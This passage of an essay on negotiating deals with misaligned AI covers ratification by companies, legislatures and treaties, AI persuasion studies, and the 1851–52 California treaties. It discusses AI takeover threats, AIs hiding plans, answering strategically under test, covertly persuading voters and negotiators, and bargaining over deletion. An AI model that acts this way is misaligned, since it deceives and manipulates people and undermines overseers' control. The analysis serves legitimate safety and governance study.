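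| Many states settle with an AI that already holds real power | Each government, plus any legislature, court or electorate its own law requires | Any state able to attack the AI or build a rival to it; the AI |

### A company's promise to its own model

A company needs the fewest approvals, because its board can usually approve a donation or a contract without asking a legislature. A shareholder might object that the money was wasted, but the directors could reply that it bought information about a dangerous fault in their own product.

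The developer can also veto deals that others want to make with its model. An outside research group may have money to offer, but it needs access to the model. The developer can refuse that access, train the model to reject offers, or delete the model.

The risk of a later reversal depends mostly on who holds the money. If the company has only promised to pay, new managers can refuse, and if the company goes bankrupt, the promise is at best one debt among many. Once the company has given the money to a foundation, later managers can't simply take it back, although creditors can sometimes recover gifts that an insolvent company made shortly before it failed. But a company that pays everything at the start has nothing left to withhold if the AI cheats.

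Escrow protects both sides but adds a veto player, because whoever decides whether the AI kept its promise can stop the payment. This may be hard to judge with a misaligned AI, since its good behaviour could be part of a longer plan. The easiest deals to complete would pay at once for something the company can check, such as a security flaw that its engineers can confirm in an afternoon. Redwood Research recommends immediate payment where possible, partly to build a record of kept promises.

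A legislature could still forbid such payments. A government that learned of a dangerous AI might also take control of the model, and its officials might not feel bound by the company's promises.

### A national government's promise

A government can offer things a company can't, such as a legal right to own property or protection from deletion by the AI's developer. In the United States, most of these would need an Act of Congress. A federal statute could override the state bans on AI personhood, so those states would have no veto over it, though their senators and representatives would vote on it.

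Suppose Congress promised an AI a fixed amount of computing power for twenty years. It could pay for the computers every year, but then either chamber could end the deal by refusing the money. It could instead buy a data centre at the start and give it to a foundation. A later Congress would find the gift much harder to reverse than an annual budget, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property. But giving away so much at the start would also make the law harder to pass.

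If a law protected an AI from deletion by forcing its developer to preserve the model or let it run, the developer might sue for compensation because it owns the model. Congress could also end the promised protection by repealing the law, which would take only ordinary majorities and the president's signature.

A president who wanted to avoid Congress could order federal agencies to preserve a model they controlled, or to give it time on government computers that Congress had already funded for broad purposes. The next president could revoke the order, just as President Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement, so this kind of promise would suit an exchange that both sides could finish within a few months. An executive order granting an AI the right to own property would be much more doubtful, given the Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs.

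A British government with a secure majority could pass an Act more easily, but its successor could repeal it just as easily. Surveys suggest that legal rights for AI would also be unpopular with American voters.

### A settlement between states and a powerful AI

In the third case, people can no longer simply switch the AI off, perhaps because it controls its own computers in several countries. Governments might offer it resources and promise not to attack it if it promises to leave people alone.

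International law has no ready-made form for a deal with an AI. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, and a 1986 convention extends similar rules to international organizations but not to AIs. Like the Moro rebels in the Philippines, an AI could not invoke the rule that a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

States could partly fill this gap with a treaty in which each promised the others to honour the settlement. If one state broke that promise, the others could complain under international law, though the AI still could not. But each state would then need its usual approvals for a treaty, including a two-thirds vote in the US Senate if the president submitted the agreement as a treaty.

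The states would also have to choose how many ratifications to require. If they required one from every state with the relevant technology, as the nuclear test ban does, a single refusal would keep the settlement from taking effect. If they required only a certain number, as the High Seas Treaty does, the settlement could take effect without a country that was still able to attack the AI. The AI would presumably care most about ratification by the few states with the means to harm it, however many others ratified.

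The Council of Europe's treaty on AI suggests how slow approval could be. The Council, a human rights organization of 46 states, set up a committee in September 2019 to study whether such a treaty was feasible. Five years later, on 5 September 2024, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature, and states could begin ratifying it. To take effect, it then needed five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members, followed by a wait of about three months. The convention commits governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are used, and it leaves out national defence. A settlement that gave an AI resources or limited military action against it would be far more contentious. Governments might move faster in an emergency, as the US Senate did when it approved NATO membership for Finland and Sweden within weeks, but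 those were two friendly democracies joining an existing alliance.

Even a fully ratified settlement would have no one to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a contract in which humans and an AI agreed not to destroy each other would not be credible, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. The parties would have to rely on their continuing ability to hurt each other, or on the gains from continued trade. A state that expected the AI to grow stronger might be tempted to attack before that happened, even if its legislature had approved the deal.

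### Authority to offer what the AI wants

Some AI safety researchers argued in 2026 that the people negotiating with an AI may lack the authority to make a worthwhile offer. An AI that has a 1 percent chance of taking over, values every share of the world's future resources equally, and would get nothing if it failed should accept any guaranteed share above 1 percent in return for not trying. Humanity as a whole might gladly make this trade. But most of humanity's future members don't exist yet, and no company or government today can commit resources that belong to them. Many people alive now would also think the danger too small to justify it.

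Putnam's negotiators had a simpler problem than people bargaining with an AI would, because each country had recognized procedures for approving a deal, even if its leader could not predict the result. No procedure exists for ratifying a promise made on behalf of humanity. An AI company has even less standing than a government to make such a promise, and a government that took the danger seriously might strongly object to private individuals bargaining with a system they knew to be misaligned.

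In a reply to Nardo, Stephen Fowler suspected that the approach would be "totally unpalatable to any major government". Fowler also objected to prominent researchers believing they had obligations to a non-human entity, and feared that individual researchers would start negotiating on their own. A manipulative AI could exploit people who felt bound to it. Requiring a second person or an outside body to approve any deal would reduce this danger, but would also give another party a veto.

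Researchers who favour deals have two main answers to the authority problem. One is to bring in governments, which can offer more than a company and enforce a deal more widely. This adds more approvals and may take so long that an early AI is no longer useful by the time they are granted. The other is to offer only what the negotiators can deliver themselves, such as money they already have or computing time on machines they own. Such an offer might satisfy an AI with modest or short-term goals, including one that mainly wants high scores in training. An AI that wanted lasting influence, the kind people would most want to bargain with, would have less reason to accept.

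## How an AI counterpart would change the politics of ratification

No legislature has voted on a deal with a misaligned AI, so treaties are the main guide to how such a vote might go. The comparison is weak in places, and some of the differences between the two are much better supported than others.

| Point of comparison | Treaty between states | Deal with an AI | Basis for the claim about AI |
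|---|---|---|---|
| Approval on the other side | Legislature, court or voters | No formal approval, but copies and later models may act differently | Today's models do vary with the prompt; the rest is inference |
| Knowledge of how ratifiers will vote | Often poor | Possibly very good | Inference |
| Access to ratifiers | Diplomacy and publicity | Private conversations with millions of people | Experiments with members of the public |
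| Remedy for a broken promise | Complaint under international law, or retaliation | No standing in court | Current law |
| Power over the other side's aims | Very little | The developer can retrain or delete the AI | Current practice |

The biggest difference is the developer's power over the AI. A developer can retrain the AI until it agrees to a deal, which no government can do to a foreign ambassador, but a promise obtained that way would be weak evidence of what the AI will do later.

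A misaligned AI would itself be a party to the deal, with its own aims. Its role would differ from that of the AI in *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal for states to build AI agents that follow instructions except where doing so would breach a chosen treaty. In that proposal, the states remain the parties and the AI helps them comply.

### Copies and successors

An AI has no senate to ratify a deal, but it may still have something like a Level II. Developers run many copies of a model at once, and today's models often behave differently when the prompt changes, so one copy might accept a deal that another ignores.

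How much this matters depends on what people want from the AI. A single copy can reveal that a model has unintended goals, but a promise not to seize power is useful only if nearly every copy that could do serious harm keeps it. If each of 1,000 copies independently had a 99.9 percent chance of keeping the promise, the chance that all would keep it would be about 37 percent. Copies share training, so their decisions are probably far from independent and the true chance would be higher, but nobody knows by how much.

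An AI could try Schelling's tactic by claiming that its copies would reject a lower offer. The developer could check this by putting the lower offer to many copies separately, which no government can do with a foreign parliament. But a copy that suspected a test might answer strategically.

A later model might have no interest in keeping its predecessor's promises, just as a new president may not support an old agreement. But Iran had no say in who succeeded Obama, whereas a developer that makes a deal with an AI also trains the model that replaces it. If the replacement didn't keep the deal, the developer could hardly accuse the original AI of breaking its word.

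Much more capable AIs might solve this problem among themselves. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which is about the dangers of superhuman AI, suggests that AIs might inspect each other's minds, merge, or jointly build a successor that represents them all. That successor would carry out the deal, so the AIs would not need a separate vote. This is speculation about systems that don't exist yet.

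### An AI that can predict the vote

An AI that had read every legislator's speeches and voting record might predict a vote better than the negotiators at Bonn did, and better than the human negotiators across the table, though this is only a reasonable guess. In a referendum, it would still have to predict which voters would turn out, which Colombia's pollsters failed to do.

Better predictions should mean fewer failed deals, because an AI that knew what the ratifiers would accept could refuse to sign an agreement they would reject, even if its human counterpart was confident they would approve it.

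But the terms could get worse for the ratifier. In the earlier pie-division example, a foreign side that has to guess the ratifier's minimum gives the ratifier 0.13 more than that minimum on average, counting failed deals as zero. If it also fears failure, it gives 0.30 more. An AI that knew the minimum would offer exactly that and keep the rest. People would lose most from being predictable when the AI had a lot to fear from failure, for example because the developer would otherwise delete it.

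Legislators could respond by passing a law that set a higher minimum. A well-informed AI would see through a bluff, but it would have to take a law that was hard to repeal seriously. The developer might also know a good deal about the AI's minimum, so the AI would not have all the advantage.

An AI that could predict the vote might also sign a deal because it expected legislators to reject the deal. The AI could gain from this if people began carrying out their side before the vote, as states do when they apply a treaty provisionally.

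### Disagreement about the danger

The no-agreement outcome for a tariff agreement is usually close to the present situation, whereas for a deal with a misaligned AI it is a danger that some ratifiers would consider enormous and others imaginary.

Suppose a country would lose 100 units in an AI takeover, and a deal would remove the risk. A legislator who thinks the risk is 10 percent should be willing to give up as much as 10 units for the deal. Among 100 legislators, 55 think the risk is 10 percent, 15 think it is 3 percent and 30 think it is 0.1 percent. Under simple majority rule, a deal can pass if the country gives up no more than 10 units. A two-thirds rule lowers that limit to 3 units, because the deal then also needs votes from at least 12 of the 15 legislators who think the risk is 3 percent.

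Suppose the AI demonstrates that it is dangerous, and the 15 raise their estimate to 10 percent. If nobody else changes position, the two-thirds limit rises from 3 units to 10. But the demonstration may also convince some of the most worried legislators that the developer should delete the AI instead of paying it. If ten of the original 55 then refuse any deal, only 60 legislators will pay more than 0.1 units. The two-thirds limit falls to 0.1, even though legislators on average now think the danger is greater.

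The disagreement would be hard to settle with evidence, because there is no record of past AI takeovers. Senators debating the test ban could at least cite decades of laboratory records.

### AI persuasion of ratifiers

Foreign negotiators have long tried to influence the people who ratify a deal, as the IMF did with Italy's unions. But if a misaligned AI were also a widely used chatbot, legislators and voters might ask it to explain the deal and so take advice from the other party without knowing it.

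*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with skilled human persuaders, involving 6,923 members of the public. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. They were not told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

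| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more. Inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

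In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Ratification votes often come long after the signing, so to affect one, an AI would have to keep talking to ratifiers or reach them shortly before the vote.

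Those participants were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do by choice. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot argued against some users' views on a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

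Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the covert persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The covert effort failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised it in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of users never encountered it. Those who did changed their views little, probably because a passing mention persuades less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it.

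A real ratification campaign could have larger or smaller effects than the experiment did. They could be smaller because Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few Americans have firm opinions, and opinions on a bitterly contested deal should be harder to change. They could be larger because the chatbot was told to be restrained, and because people would probably ask about a deal that was in the news. Even a 1-point shift among all voters would have reversed Colombia's 2016 referendum, which the government lost by 0.4 points. But the experiment can't rule out that the true shift was zero, and an AI would need to reach nearly the whole electorate to move the overall vote that much.

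Neither experiment tested legislators, whose votes depend on party leaders as well as their own judgment. The party-line votes on the test ban treaty suggest that even if an AI persuaded a senator, the senator might still vote with the party.

Negotiators would probably be the most exposed to AI persuasion, because they would have long written conversations with the AI about the subject in dispute, much like the participants whose opinions moved most. Ratifiers could protect themselves by not talking to the AI, or by accepting only short written statements from it, since it lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write at their pace.

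### The California treaties of 1851–52

A weaker party that trusts a negotiator's promise can lose a great deal if ratification fails. In 1851 and early 1852, three federal commissioners signed eighteen treaties with Native nations in California, which the United States had recently taken from Mexico and which gold miners were overrunning. *The Indians of California*, a 1942 ruling by the federal Court of Claims, estimated that between a third and a half of the state's tribes and bands had signed.

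The signatories gave up their claims to all other land in return for reserves totalling about 8.5 million acres, along with livestock, tools and schools. One treaty promised nine communities 227 square miles and 200 head of cattle, according to the Mechoopda tribe's *Treaties*.

The commissioners may not have had the authority to promise so much. Historian Harry Kelsey's *The California Indian Treaty Myth* (1973) shows that Congress had removed any mention of Native land claims from the bill creating their posts, and had voted only $25,000 for making treaties. The commissioners asked Washington whether to recognize any Native right to the land, received no answer and went ahead. When the first treaty reached Washington, the head of the Indian Bureau told them the bureau was "highly gratified". The commissioners went on to order nearly a million dollars' worth of goods.

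California's governor and state senate objected to reserving land that might hold gold or be good for farming. On 8 July 1852 the US Senate rejected all eighteen treaties without a dissenting vote. (The Court of Claims gives the date as 28 June.) The Senate's records give no reasons, but Kelsey argues that most of Congress already believed Native Californians had no legal title to sell.

The Senate kept its printed copies of the treaties under an order of secrecy until January 1905. Kelsey denies that this was a conspiracy, because Senate rules made all treaties secret until the Senate voted otherwise, and the originals went back to the Interior Department, where scholars later used them. But the originals in Washington were of little use to the signatories, most of whom could not read English. According to a museum announcement in *Reservation News*, nobody told them that the Senate had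 rejected the treaties. Many had already moved to the promised reserves, according to *The War of Extermination and Traditional Food Gathering by Tribes in California* on the history blog NDN History Research.

Over the following decades, settlers and miners killed many Native Californians or drove them from their land, and disease killed many more. Miller (2013), in *Primary Sources on C. E. Kelsey and the Northern California Indian Association*, writes that by 1900 those in northern California who lived outside its three reservations had "virtually no legal rights". The secrecy order ended because a lawyer for a Christian charity found the treaties and got the Senate to release them just before it voted on a bill to help these people.

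Native Californians could not sue over the treaties until Congress passed a special law in 1928, and even then the state's attorney general had to bring the case for them. The Court of Claims held that they had no legal claim under any treaty, only a moral one that Congress had chosen to recognize. The law set the land's value at $1.25 an acre, and the court allowed no interest. The promised land, goods and services were valued at about $17 million. The government deducted about $12 million that it had since spent on Native Californians, including on schools, which left about $5 million in 1944.

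Each person received $150, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs (1965). A separate commission later awarded $29.1 million for land the United States had taken in 1853. Steven Newcomb, a Shawnee and Lenape writer, objects in ICT's *The Court of Claims Ruling in California Indians K-344* that the 1942 ruling paid for a broken promise without recognizing any right to the land.

The treaties failed at least partly because the Senate had so little to lose by rejecting them. Settlers were taking the land anyway, and the signatories had no court to appeal to and no ally in Congress strong enough to help. An AI that disclosed its goals before a vote would be in a similar position, because people would keep the information whether or not they gave the AI anything in return.

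The Native Californian case differs from a deal with an AI in important ways. Native Californians were people defending their homes, and refusing to ratify their treaties was a grave wrong, whatever authority the commissioners had. A misaligned AI might have no feelings or interests that can be wronged, and legislators could have good reasons to refuse it. An AI can also withhold its information until it is paid, while the tribes that signed could not keep the miners off their land. Descendants and reformers eventually won some compensation for the broken treaties. A deleted AI would leave no descendants to press its claim, although an AI that survived might grow much stronger than the people who had refused to pay it.

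### Obstacle or safeguard

The California treaties support the view that domestic vetoes destroy the credibility a deal needs. The AI in the earlier example would trade a 1 percent chance of takeover for a guaranteed 1 percent of the world's resources. If it had to reveal itself before the vote and expected only a 50 percent chance of approval, it would want an offer of 2 percent. But legislators are less likely to approve a larger offer. If doubling the offer halved its chance of approval, the AI would expect half a percent on average whatever the negotiators offered, so it would always refuse.

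The reply is that this problem comes from the order of events. If legislators approved and funded the payment first, the AI would risk little by waiting for their decision, and once the law had passed, the same vetoes would protect the AI by making the law harder to repeal. But legislators would have to vote money for a system that had not yet admitted to anything, and few would want to defend that at an election. Small deals that both sides complete at the same time avoid the question of who goes first, but they can't secure lasting restraint.

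Others see the veto as protection against a negotiator whom the AI has deceived or coerced. The persuasion experiments strengthen their case, since even a careful negotiator might come to believe false claims after weeks of conversation. A company's negotiators may also want a deal for commercial reasons while the public bears the risk. The Vienna Convention lets a state escape a treaty if the other side deceived, bribed or coerced its negotiator, but this remedy covers only treaties between states and comes after the signing, whereas ratifiers can reject a deal before it takes effect.

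A veto protects against a misleading AI only if the ratifiers form their own view. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of misleading any one reviewer. Three independent reviewers would all be misled less than 3 percent of the time, but three who relied on the same briefing from the negotiator might all be misled 30 percent of the time. Ratifiers also usually know less about the subject than the negotiators, so they may reject a good deal or approve a bad one. A veto is little help against a threat to the whole country, because the legislators would face the same pressure as the negotiator.

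A third group thinks that a sufficiently powerful AI would make human consent irrelevant. *If Anyone Builds It* compares human ownership in a world of superhuman AIs to a city where mice legally own most of the property and make the big decisions. People would soon be running the city regardless of the law. On this view, AIs could respect each other's property without respecting ours, just as people don't regard a farmer who takes a hen's eggs as a thief. If so, a Senate vote on a settlement with such an AI would be a formality.

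Some writers on AI and economics reply that people will start with nearly all the computers, factories and money. AIs that worked within human law could use these and would outgrow any that tried to build an economy alone. By the time AIs no longer needed human property, they might depend on the same courts and contracts that protect it. Critics answer that groups which lose economic importance seldom keep political power for long, and cite the European aristocracy. The two sides disagree about how long people would have something to bargain with, but both views imply that a veto is strongest while an AI still needs something people can refuse to give.
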